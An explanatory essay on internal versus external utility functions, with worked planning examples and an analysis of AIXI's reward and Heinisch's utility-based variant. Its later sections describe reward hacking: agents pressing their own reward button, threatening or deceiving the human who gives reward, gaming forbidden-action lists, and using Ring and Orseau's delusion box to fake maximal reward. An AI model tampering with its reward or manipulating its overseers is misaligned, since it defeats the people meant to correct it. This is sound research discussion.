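# Internal and External Utility Functions: Must a Planning Agent Be Able to Evaluate Imagined Histories?

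## Histories, utility and planning

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose under risk, and researchers in artificial intelligence use them to specify what an agent should pursue. An agent with an internal utility function can use it to score any course of events the agent imagines, including the great majority that never happen. An external utility function scores only the course of events that does happen. Because a planning agent compares courses of events before any of them has taken place, the question is whether it must have an internal utility function.

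Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

### Actions, percepts and histories

At each step, an agent performs an action and its environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and, in some models, a numerical reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. His example of reward is chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

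A history is the record of this exchange in order, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$, where $a_t$ is the action and $e_t$ the percept at step $t$. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow both finite and infinite histories, since the interaction between an agent and its environment may end.

An agent lives through only one of many possible histories and can at most imagine the others. With two actions and two percepts, each step can go four ways, so there are sixteen histories of length two and just over a million of length ten.

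A history contains more than a state, which is the condition of the environment at one moment. Two chess games can reach the same state through different histories of moves. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the current state holds everything relevant to the future (the Markov assumption), so the agent can ignore how it got there. Wyeth and Hutter do not make this assumption because they study universal agents, which are supposed to succeed across a vast range of environments, and in such a setting anything in the past might matter.

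A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each available action, based on the history so far. The environment determines the probability of each percept given that history and the next action. The probability of a whole history is the product of these action and percept probabilities at each step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an example in which the environment produces observation 1 with probability 0.8 and observation 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. A deterministic agent then observes 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

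The agent seldom knows the true environment, so it has to rely on a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the percepts that would follow its actions. Sutton and Barto, in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, distinguish two kinds of model with the example of a dozen dice. A distribution model lists every possible total with its probability, while a sample model produces one total at a time, drawn according to those probabilities. A world model can have the same mathematical form as an environment, and Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, use one definition for both. They add that the agent typically learns its model and that the model is often only an approximation.

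### Reward, utility and value

Reward, utility and value are all numbers, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A reward arrives at a single step of the actual history. Agents in reinforcement learning try to collect a large total reward, usually discounted so that a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps ahead contributes 0.81 to the total.

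A utility function $u$ assigns a number to a whole history. Wyeth and Hutter treat the sum of a history's discounted rewards as a special case, and they admit any other function on histories that meets a continuity condition (roughly, events far enough in the future must make little difference). For instance, a utility function might give 1 to every history in which the agent returns a borrowed book by step 50 and 0 to every other, with no reward anywhere in the percepts. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that one can translate utility back into rewards by defining the reward for a step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. They also point out that such a reward depends in general on the entire history, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

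A value function gives the expected total of future reward or utility from a given point on, and it depends on the policy the agent will follow as well as on the environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as $V(h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$, the expectation of the discounted total $R$ given the history $h$ so far. For example, if a chess player wins 70% of the time from some position and otherwise loses, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the position's value without discounting is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, although the reward at that move is 0. An agent can estimate such values from a world model or, in one form of model-free learning, from experienced rewards alone.

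### Expected utility

An agent that is unsure what will follow its action faces a gamble over histories. The standard way to price the gamble is to multiply the utility of each history by its probability and add up the results. For an action $x$,

$$EU(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, u(h).$$

The usual justification is a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s, proved that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that its preferences do not run in a circle. Independence means that its preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Continuity means that,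 for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The agent's preferences determine the utility function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales.

The outcomes in the theorem can be states or whole histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the theorem to lotteries over trajectories (another word for histories) to get a function from trajectories to real numbers. The choice of outcomes changes what the axioms forbid. Suppose a man swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for some chocolate, and the chocolate plus a penny for the apple he started with, and is happy with each swap. If the outcomes are the things he owns, his preferences are circular and violate the axiom of transitivity. But if they are whole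 histories, he may just prefer one in which he spends the afternoon trading, and that preference isn't circular. Utility functions on histories can therefore represent almost any behavior as the pursuit of a goal.

### Choosing between two actions

Planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several alternatives. Sutton and Barto use the word a little more broadly, for any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. In both senses, planning uses simulated experience generated by the model, whereas learning uses experience of the real environment.

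A driver has to get across a mountain range. Action $a$ is the road over the pass and action $b$ is the long road through the valley. According to her world model the pass is open with probability 0.8, and she then arrives early; call this history $h_1$. With probability 0.2 there is snow and she spends the night in the car, which is $h_2$. The valley road leads for certain to $h_3$, in which she arrives late. Let the utilities of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be 10, −20 and 3. Then

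$$EU(a) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 8 - 4 = 4, \qquad EU(b) = 1 \times 3 = 3.$$

Action $a$ is worth 4 and action $b$ is worth 3, so she takes the pass.

The choice is close. The valley road would be better if the chance of an open pass fell below about 0.77, or if the utility of a night in the snow fell below −25. In both cases she still likes $h_1$ best and $h_2$ least, so a ranking of the three histories is not enough to decide between the actions. She also needs to know how much worse the night in the snow is. The zero and unit of the utility scale don't affect her choice. If she doubles every utility and adds 5, the two actions are worth 13 and 11, and the pass is still better.

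The calculation takes its probabilities from the world model and its utilities from the goal. Bowling and colleagues insist on this separation. In their account, a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment, and the environment then limits which histories can occur.

### Planning over several steps

Most actions can be followed by others. Suppose the driver who takes $a$ finds out at the foot of the pass whether it is open, and can then go on or turn back. Turning back loses her half a day, which she values at −2 whatever the weather. The tree now has five complete histories.

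| First action | Percept | Second action | History | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (pass) | open, 0.8 | go on | $h_1$ | 10 |
| $a$ (pass) | open, 0.8 | turn back | $h_4$ | −2 |
| $a$ (pass) | snow, 0.2 | go on | $h_2$ | −20 |
| $a$ (pass) | snow, 0.2 | turn back | $h_5$ | −2 |
| $b$ (valley) | clear, 1 | go on | $h_3$ | 3 |

She could compare fixed sequences of moves. "Take the pass and go on" is worth 4, as before, and "take the pass and turn back" is worth −2. But with a fixed sequence, she can't use what she learns on the way. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the general point that an agent that cannot tell what will happen when it acts needs a plan for reacting to what it observes.

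Expectimax finds such a plan. It starts from the ends of the tree and works back to the present, taking a maximum wherever the agent chooses and an average wherever the environment does. If the pass is open, the driver does better to go on, so that point in the tree is worth 10. If there is snow, she does better to turn back, and that point is worth −2. One step earlier she does not know which she will meet, so she takes the average, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. At the root she chooses the pass because 7.6 is more than the valley road's 3, and she plans to turn back if she sees snow. Being able to react to what she finds raises the value of $a$ from 4 to 7.6.

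For a tree of any depth the same rule reads

$$V(h) = \max_x \sum_e P(e \mid h, x)\, V(hxe),$$

where $hxe$ is the history $h$ with action $x$ and percept $e$ at the end of it, and $V(h) = u(h)$ once the history is complete. Hibbard's version has the same alternation, except that it counts a discounted utility at every step along the way as well.

The maxima and averages have to follow the order of events, as Hutter remarks. He compares this to minimax, in which a game-playing program alternates between the best move for itself and the opponent's reply that is worst for it. The driver's example shows the effect of a wrong order. If she fixes both of her moves before averaging over the weather, her best plan is worth 4. If she averages last, choosing both moves separately for each kind of weather, she gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. That figure is too high, because to take the valley road on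 exactly the days when the pass has snow, she would have to know the weather when she sets out, and she does not.

Veness and colleagues treat each node of the tree as a history. A history that ends in a percept is a decision node, where the agent takes a maximum, and one that ends in an action is a chance node, where it averages. With two actions and ten percepts, there are 3.2 million histories five steps long and about ten trillion that are ten steps long, too many to search in full. Veness and colleagues wanted a workable approximation to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments, so their program samples possible futures from its world model. It keeps a running average at each node it visits and samples more often from the branches that look good so far.

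Sampling reduces the number of imagined histories that need a score, but each sampled history still needs one. The driver likewise needs a utility for each of the three histories in the first calculation. She can get the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 from her world model, which she might have learned from past winters. But she cannot derive the utility of −20 for $h_2$ from a forecast of snow, however accurate, and none of the three histories has happened when she chooses. She therefore needs another source for the three utilities before she acts.

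## Two kinds of utility function, told apart by what the agent can evaluate

The driver knew the utility of every possible journey before she set out. Suppose she sends a courier instead and pays him according to the same five utilities, with a deduction if the number is negative, but doesn't tell him the numbers. He faces the same roads and weather, but he learns the utility of only the journey he makes, when she pays him. The function is therefore internal to her and external to him. If she gives him a copy of the table before he leaves, the function becomes internal to him too, although it hasn't changed.

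### Definitions

Let $H$ be the set of histories an agent can represent, including at least two that differ in what happens next, and let $u$ be a utility function on $H$. The function $u$ is internal to the agent if the agent can obtain $u(h)$ for every $h$ in $H$ before it acts, whether or not $h$ ever occurs. It is external if it yields a score only for the one history $h^*$ that occurs, whether or not the agent sees that score.

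Under both definitions, a function is internal or external only relative to a particular agent. The function's content can be anything.

Whether an agent can evaluate a utility function, as the definition of "internal" requires, depends on the agent's time and computing power. For example, a utility function might assign 1 to a history if a certain thousand-digit number in it has exactly two prime factors, and 0 otherwise. This function can be defined in one line, but an agent with a minute to decide may be unable to evaluate it. If it can't, the function is not internal for that agent in any useful sense.

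An internal utility function can be a procedure that computes a history's score when the agent considers that history, rather than a stored list of scores. For long histories, only a procedure is feasible. An agent that can evaluate a utility function also need not be motivated by it. For example, an accountant can work out a rival firm's profit under any scenario without wanting the profit to be large.

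The two kinds do not cover every case. The driver might show the courier three of her five utilities, which would give him more than an external function but less than an internal one. He can also guess the missing numbers and evaluate the resulting function on any journey, so his estimated utility is internal even though the true utility remains external.

### Grades of access

Between full access and none there are several grades.

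| What the agent has | Scores it can get before acting | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A formula it can compute | Exact, for every history it can represent | Internal |
| A black box it can query on any history | Exact, for every history it submits | Internal |
| A costly or noisy judge of imagined histories | Approximate, or for a few histories only | In between |
| A score shown for the actual history | None | External |
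| A score never shown | None | External |

A planner can use a utility function in the same way whether it is an open formula or a black box. Millidge (2022), in *AGI will have learnt reward models*, sketches a planner in a few lines of Python. The world model generates trajectories, a loop calls the utility function on each one, and the planner executes the plan with the highest score. He describes the planner and the utility function as modules that can be combined in any way, as long as their inputs and outputs match.

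The formula can still save a great deal of work. Suppose the borrowed book example now has histories of ten steps and an earlier deadline. An agent that has the formula knows that nothing after the book's return can matter, so it stops searching that branch. An agent that has only the box and doesn't know what it computes may have to submit all of the million or so possible histories.

A judge is slower and less reliable. Suppose the driver does not know her own mind and asks a friend to score the three journeys in the simple version of her choice, where the pass is worth 4 and the valley road 3. The friend's answers are right on average, but each carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. If she asks once about each journey, the error in the difference between the two roads has a standard deviation of

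$$5\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 1^2} \approx 6.5.$$

The true difference is 1, so she picks the wrong road about 44% of the time. If she asks a hundred times about each journey, 300 questions in all, the standard deviation falls to 0.65 and she picks the wrong road about 6% of the time. If the friend dislikes mountain roads, asking more often will not remove that bias.

An agent may be able to measure the utility of what actually happens without being able to evaluate imagined histories. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops a theory of agents that do not perceive their reward but can estimate it with an experiment that may itself reduce the reward. In one example, a machine pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at the metal, but doing so also makes the manipulators inside thrash about and ruin the shape. Opening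 the shutter only lets the machine learn about the metal actually in the box, whereas a friend who hears a description of a journey can judge it even if nobody has taken it. The paperclip function may still be internal to the machine if it can count the clips in an imagined box, but the shutter does not make it internal.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent perceives its reward at every step. The same essay mentions two ways this can happen. The reward may arrive through a separate input channel, or the agent may be given a way to compute it from the history so far. An agent that can compute its reward can also do so for an imagined history, so its function is internal, whereas an input channel supplies rewards only for the actual history.

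An external function can become internal through memory if the world is small enough and the agent has enough repetition. The courier has only five possible journeys, so once he has made each of them and remembers what he was paid, he has reconstructed the card. This doesn't work for histories of ten steps, because most of the million possibilities will never come up.

Scores that the agent never sees also differ in whether anyone could find them out. In the same essay, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She usually won't see the result, but somebody could go and check. In other problems, no experiment could provide any information about the reward. The essay describes one where two hypotheses predict the same observations but imply opposite actions, so the agent can never learn from experience which action is right.

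### Five cases

A player who knows the rules of chess has an internal utility function on complete games. She can imagine any sequence of moves to the end and tell from the final position whether it is a win, a loss or a draw. Millidge uses chess and Go as examples of games with a known and easily computed utility function. Unfinished games are harder to evaluate because the rules assign no score to a position in the middle. To estimate how a game would turn out, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue used a handcrafted formula based on such things as the number of pieces, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a learned value function. Knowing the rules does not give a player these estimates. A child who moves the pieces without knowing the rules, and whose uncle tells her at the end that she has lost, has only an external utility function.

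When an exam is marked afterwards, the function that assigns the marks is external to the candidate and internal to an examiner with a complete marking scheme. A multiple-choice paper with twenty questions and four options each has about 1.1 trillion possible answer sheets, and the candidate learns the mark only for the one she submits. But a candidate who can solve every question could mark any other sheet herself, because she has in effect worked out the answer key. The classification therefore depends on what the candidate knows, even though the paper, the key and the marks are the same for everyone. With an essay paper, even a strong candidate can only estimate the marks.

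Reward from a person pressing a button is harder to classify because it involves two functions. Suppose a trainer watches a robot and presses a button whenever she approves of what it has done. One function counts the presses that appear in the robot's percepts. This function is internal because the robot can count presses in an imagined history as well as in the actual one. It needs its world model only to predict which actions would lead to a press. The other function is the trainer's approval, which is external to the robot. Each press gives the robot a little information about that function's value for the actual history. The two functions diverge as soon as the robot reaches the button and presses it itself, since the count then rises whether or not the trainer approves. The same two kinds of function are easy to confuse in AIXI's reward.

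Biological fitness is external to nearly every animal, and no animal receives a score. If a bird's fitness is the number of its chicks that survive to breed, the bird does not learn this number and cannot compute it for clutches it never laid, but a biologist can. If each of four eggs would have a 50% chance of producing a breeding adult, and each of seven eggs only 25%, the expected numbers are 2 and 1.75, so the smaller clutch is better. The function is internal to the biologist, even though the biologist has no stake in the bird's descendants. Animals are guided by something other than fitness. In the online discussion *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?*, a contributor points out that human brains mainly serve secondary drives, such as those for love and friendship, which went along with reproductive success over evolutionary time. Someone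 who imagines a dinner with friends can evaluate it by those drives without thinking about grandchildren.

A thermostat has no internal utility function because it has no imagined histories to apply one to. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that models agents by their interfaces with the world, describes such devices as mapping each internal state to one of a small number of actions. The thermostat compares the present temperature with its setting and switches the heating on or off. Without the requirement that $H$ contain at least two different futures, any function would count as internal to the thermostat, since there would be no history on which it could fail. An engineer may score the thermostat by minus the sum of the squared distances of its readings from 20 degrees, so readings of 18, 19 and 20 have a utility of −5. This function is external because the thermostat never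 receives the score, but the engineer can use it to compare thermostats she has not built yet.

### Reward and utility

Both rewards and utilities can be internal or external. The courier faces a utility function on whole journeys that is external to him. If an agent knows the rule by which its rewards are computed, its reward function is internal. It is easy to equate reward with external and utility with internal because rewards arrive from outside and people tend to think of utilities as something an agent has.

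Millidge treats reward functions and utility functions as interchangeable, arguing that one can design a reward function to represent any finite utility function and vice versa. Bowling and colleagues' translation supports this claim about what the functions can express, as long as the reward may depend on the entire history. But the claim doesn't address who can evaluate the functions.

A commenter under the post objected that Millidge had conflated several things, and separated them using the metaphor of map and territory, where the territory is the world and a map is someone's representation of it. In this scheme, the reward signal and the agent are both in the territory. A value function is a map that compresses information derived from the reward signal. A reward model is part of the agent's map, and the agent uses it to track the reward signal. A goal is also in the agent's map and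 can concern almost anything. A utility function is in the map of outside observers, who use it to describe the agent's behavior.

The scheme fits the distinction between internal and external utility functions well on most of these points. The reward signal scores what actually happens, and the agent can apply a reward model to what it only imagines. The commenter also explains why having a reward model is different from pursuing reward. Someone who puts a candy back because they think "if I eat this candy, it will reinforce a bad habit" has predicted a reward and used the prediction to avoid the reward.

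The commenter, however, uses "utility function" more narrowly than this report does, and would call what an agent consults when it scores an imagined history a "goal" or "reward model" instead. So the disagreement with Millidge is partly about words and partly about a prediction. The commenter thinks AI systems will probably sometimes plan with explicit goals, but are unlikely to plan using an explicit utility calculator defined for every situation. The commenter offers no evidence for this, and even if it is right, such a system could still score the few histories it considers at any one time.

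### Utility functions in the agent and in the observer

The commenter's usage follows a long tradition. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the utility function summarizes an agent's preferences, and the agent can satisfy the axioms without computing anything.

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how an observer can construct such a summary for any behavior. Given any policy, let $U(h, a) = 1$ if the policy chooses action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility. For the thermostat, $U$ is 1 when it turns the heating on below 20 degrees or off above 20 degrees. The thermostat maximizes this function perfectly without any change in how it works.

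An observer wrote this kind of utility function down after looking at the agent's policy, and the agent didn't need it to choose. We therefore can't infer from the function's existence whether the agent has access to it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* avoids this problem by stipulating that its agents maximize an explicit utility function, which is a claim about the mechanism that produces their behavior.

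A fitted function can still match something inside the agent. If an observer watches the driver choose for several winters and infers her five utilities correctly, the numbers in the observer's notebook are also in the driver's head. But to know that the numbers match, the observer needs evidence about how she makes her choices, because the choices alone would also fit the trivial function or an automaton that looked up each choice in a list.

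### Percepts and world states

Utility functions also differ in what they are about. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* separates four kinds of subject matter and illustrates them with toy agents. A paperclip maximizer cares about the state of the environment. "Virtual reality bot" cares about its observations and wants to build itself a perfect simulation. "Meditation bot" cares only about its own inner peace, and "twitch bot" only about the action of twitching. The essay calls meditation bot's utility function "internal-based" because it values the agent's internal state. In this report, "internal" refers instead to the agent's ability to evaluate its utility function.

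An agent may be unable to evaluate a utility function even if it depends only on the agent's own actions. A candidate's mark in a multiple-choice exam depends only on the boxes she ticks, but it is external to her if she doesn't know the answers. Alice's utility function, by contrast, is internal, although it depends on the health of people far away whom she cannot see. She can judge that a world in which a child survives is better than one in which the child dies. She can evaluate any complete description of the world, even though she doesn't know which description is true.

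*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example of an agent that can observe everything relevant about the state but cannot tell whether it is doing well. A robot must sort balls into bins by weight. Some are solid gold and others are solid silver. The robot sees the color, size and position of every ball, but it does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell whether it is sorting them correctly until it does an experiment to find out what a ball weighs.

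Alice and the robot have utilities that depend on facts outside their histories. One can convert such a utility into a function on histories by taking an expectation. If $U(w)$ is the utility of a complete course of the world $w$, let

$$u(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid h\,],$$

which is the expected utility of the world given everything the agent has done and perceived. An agent that can compute this expectation has an internal utility function on histories even though it never observes $U$. For any policy, the average of $u$ over histories equals the average of $U$ over worlds, so the conversion leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

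The conversion does change regret, which is how far an agent falls short of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Suppose the sorting robot thinks gold and silver are equally likely to be heavier, and a correctly sorted ball is worth 1. If the robot sorts its first ball without weighing anything, it expects 0.5. A reference agent that knows which is heavier gets 1, so the expected regret is 0.5. After the conversion, the reference agent also gets only 0.5 for that ball, because $u$ scores a history using only the information in it, and this history contains no weighing yet. The regret falls to zero even though the robot knows no more than before, so the essay keeps the unseen reward when it analyzes how well an agent learns.

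### Ends and means

An internal utility function need not contain the agent's terminal goals, which it wants for their own sake, though people sometimes expect it to. It can contain instrumental goals, which the agent wants as a means to something else. For example, a chess player can count the pieces in any position she imagines, but she wants them only in order to win. An agent may also be unable to evaluate a terminal goal, as with the candidate who wants a good mark for its own sake.

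An agent can evaluate a utility function perfectly even if the function mixes goals with the means of reaching them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often do this, because people's beliefs about how to reach their goals slip into the reward. Suppose a chess teacher gives a program 9 points for still having its queen at the end of the game and 5 for winning. The program's utility function is internal, because the program can score every imagined game exactly. But it will prefer a draw with its queen, worth 9 points, to a win by a queen sacrifice, worth 5, even though the teacher wanted it to win.

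Value functions also include instrumental worth, because they give a position credit for what it is likely to lead to. In a discussion of *distinctions when discussing utility functions*, one commenter assumes that utility functions apply by default to worldlines (complete courses of events) and asks whether a function on anything else should be called a value function instead. This report uses the terms in a similar way.

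### Other names for the contrast

"Internal" and "external" are not standard labels, and writers who discuss similar distinctions tend to name only one side or draw the line elsewhere. Millidge's "utility oracle" is a built-in function that gives a consistent score to any state of the world, which makes it an especially strong form of internal utility function. The terms "perceptible" and "imperceptible" reward divide the external cases by whether the agent sees the score of what actually happens, but leave open whether it can score anything else.

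Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, distinguishes the "world utility" of a whole collective of computing processes from the "private utility" that each process can be seen as striving to maximize. The designer tries to choose private utilities so that the collective does well by the world utility. This distinction resembles the one between external and internal utility functions, but it depends on whose performance a function measures rather than on what the agent can evaluate. A process might be able to compute both of Wolpert's functions or neither.

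In an exchange collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls AIXI an example of "grader-optimization", on the grounds that its reward signal comes from outside the agent. Wyeth and Hutter similarly write that AIXI models only agents that maximize "an external reward signal", and they extend it to other utility functions. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's forum post introducing their paper, calls these "general utility functions" and does not use the labels internal and external. In both descriptions, "external" or "outside" refers to where the reward comes from. Whether AIXI can evaluate the rewards in a history it only imagines is a separate question, and depends on how its percepts are defined.

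## From a reward signal to a utility function: the case of AIXI

AIXI's action rule shows how it can plan by comparing imagined histories even though the rewards it pursues come from outside it.

### The action rule

Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), built the agent in two stages. He first assumed that the agent knows how probable each response of its environment is. Planning is then the expectimax calculation, and Hutter remarks that there is nothing new in it. He then replaced the known probabilities with a mixture of all computable environments, which he wrote as the Greek letter ξ (xi), hence the name AIXI. At step $k$, the agent takes the action

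$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where each percept $e_i$ consists of an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program that takes a sequence of actions as input and returns a sequence of percepts. The last sum runs over all programs that return both the percepts the agent has received and the ones it is now imagining. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. The bracket is the total reward from the present step to the horizon $m$, the last step the agent considers. The alternating maxima and sums of expectimax are to the left of the bracket.

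The weights become probabilities when divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the actual past. Alex Mennen points out in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, an online essay, that this total is the same whatever the agent does next, so the formula can leave it out. No computer can do the calculation exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish.

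We can still work a small case by hand. Suppose the courier plans like AIXI, and only two programs fit everything he has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. If he takes the pass, the first program returns an open road and a payment of 10, and the second returns snow and a deduction of 20. If he takes the valley road, both return a late arrival and a payment of 3. Because it is two bits shorter, the first program has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The pass is therefore worth 4 and the valley road 3, as they were for the driver.

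Now add a third program, also 12 bits long, in which the pass is open but the customer dislikes early arrivals and deducts 8. The three probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the pass is worth

$$\tfrac{4}{6}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times(-20) + \tfrac{1}{6}\times(-8) = 2.$$

The courier takes the valley road, even though the chance of an open pass has risen from 0.8 to 0.83. He treats both the weather and the customer's wishes as features of a program he has to guess. This is why Hutter could present his theory as solving the problem of an unknown goal as well as an unknown environment.

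### Reward as part of the percept

Hutter starts with an agent and an environment that exchange symbols, and whose roles are mathematically indistinguishable until he splits the agent's input into a regular part and a "credit", his early word for reward. He explains that humans will eventually be the environment the system communicates with, and will want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong. He calls the total credit the system's utility.

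The rewards therefore come from outside, but the planner can evaluate every imagined history because each imagined percept includes an imagined reward. The history "open pass, paid 10" is worth 10 to the courier, and "open pass, fined 8" is worth −8. He can calculate these values before he leaves, without asking the customer, and he needs his world model only to estimate how likely each history is. Total reward, as a function of percept histories, is thus an internal utility function for AIXI.

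The purpose behind the reward remains external. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent plays a long series of chess games and receives a credit of 1 after each win. AIXI starts without knowing the rules, so it has to learn from its percepts how the pieces move and that checkmate earns the credit. If the referee mixed up the players and gave the credit for losses, AIXI would learn to lose. It would score very well by its own utility function, which counts credits, but very badly by the one the organizers intended.

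AIXI can evaluate a history exactly if the history includes the rewards; otherwise it has to estimate. Suppose the courier imagines an open pass and an early arrival, but no payment. The first and third programs both fit this history. They give rewards of 10 and −8 and have weights of 4 to 1, so he expects (4 × 10 − 8)/5 = 6.4. This estimate of utility could be badly wrong, whereas his score for "open pass, paid 10" could not, because that history includes the payment.

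### The dispute over whether AIXI has a utility function

Millidge's *AGI will have learnt utility functions* treats AIXI as the standard example of an agent with a fixed, built-in utility function. Commenting on the Alignment Forum post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that this misdescribes AIXI. In his account, AIXI receives reward through an input channel. Its world models predict this input along with everything else, and AIXI updates them when the predictions fail. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Byrnes concluded that "AIXI has no utility function", but added that there was a decent chance he was confused.

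Byrnes is right that nothing in AIXI takes a description of the world and computes how good it is. Mennen writes the reward in AIXI's formula as $r(x)$, where $r$ extracts a reward value from an observation, and AIXI evaluates a history only by extracting these values and adding them up. But the sum still gives a score for every percept history the agent can imagine, which is enough to meet the definition of an internal utility function. AIXI has an exact utility function on histories that include rewards, an estimated one on histories without them, and no built-in one on states of the world.

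The choice of description affects where one looks for mistakes. An agent with a built-in utility function on world states can be wrong about what will happen, but not about how that function scores a given state. AIXI can also be wrong about which states bring reward. Byrnes mentions that AIXI explores too little and can be permanently confused about the rewards of actions it does not take.

The courier can get stuck in this way. Suppose he has thirty journeys left, each of the three programs returns the same result every day, and the third deducts 1,000 for an early arrival instead of 8. Trying the pass once would earn him about 166 less on average than taking the valley road. What he learned would gain him only about 4.7 on each of the remaining 29 journeys, or about 135 in all. So he takes the valley road thirty times. All three programs return the same result for the valley road, so taking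 it never changes their weights, and he never finds out whether the fine was real.

Millidge objects to putting the reward in the percept. He argues that experiences in the real world do not come with reward values attached, and that the reward function properly belongs to the agent, although in practice the environment's designers write it. If he is right, AIXI's formula assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of specifying what is good.

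### A utility for the whole history

In 2012 Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research organization concerned with the safety of AI, took the reward out of AIXI's percepts. In place of the sum of rewards in the action rule, she put a single number,

$$U(a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_mo_m),$$

a utility for the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. The rest of the rule stays as it was.

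Heinisch's second essay, *Save the princess*, explains what she wanted to avoid. If a man called Bob rewards an agent by pressing a button, a sufficiently clever agent need not further Bob's goals. It can threaten him, deceive him, or replace him with someone more compliant. A commenter objected that she had shown only that this could happen. IBM's Deep Blue could not have blackmailed its programmers, however much computing power it had, because it could act only on a chessboard. The objection is fair. The argument holds only if the agent can reach Bob and manipulating him is easier than doing what he wants.

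Heinisch's form is at least as general as Hutter's. If the observations still contain rewards, $U$ can add them up, and the agent then behaves like the original AIXI. However, a designer has to specify $U$ before the agent starts, which means deciding the score of every possible record, including records of situations nobody has thought of. Bob only has to recognize a good outcome when he sees one, and he can change his mind. For this reason, Heinisch regarded her approach as strictly harder than giving rewards. She also regarded it as strictly safer, but that claim seems too strong. A designer who can choose any function could choose one that is better or worse than a sum of button presses, and Bob is not there to correct a bad choice later.

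Her agent can evaluate any record exactly but still be wrong about what the record is evidence of. Mennen objected that $U$ depends only on what the agent does and sees, not directly on what happens outside. Because $U$ covers actions too, it could penalize those that look like tampering with the agent's own inputs, but Mennen expected the agent to exploit any gap in the list of forbidden actions. Heinisch later described the danger herself, using the image from her second title. The designers assign high values to records they associate with saving a damsel in distress, and the agent saves a princess by playing Super Mario.

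### The delusion box

The year before Heinisch's proposal, Ring and Orseau examined how agents with different utility functions treat their own inputs in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They placed a device called the delusion box between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action has two parts, one sent to the world and the other a program for the box. The world returns an observation, the box transforms it according to the program, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

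Ring and Orseau then compared four agents that plan like AIXI but differ in what they score and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment when its observations satisfy the goal | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
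| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its history was beforehand | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to weigh the box against honest work. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. If it uses the box, it can count on at least $p$ per step. If it does not, it can hope for at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which allows for a maximal reward of 1 if there is no box. The first figure exceeds the second when

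$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 without the box will therefore start using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 may not do so until it is 91% sure.

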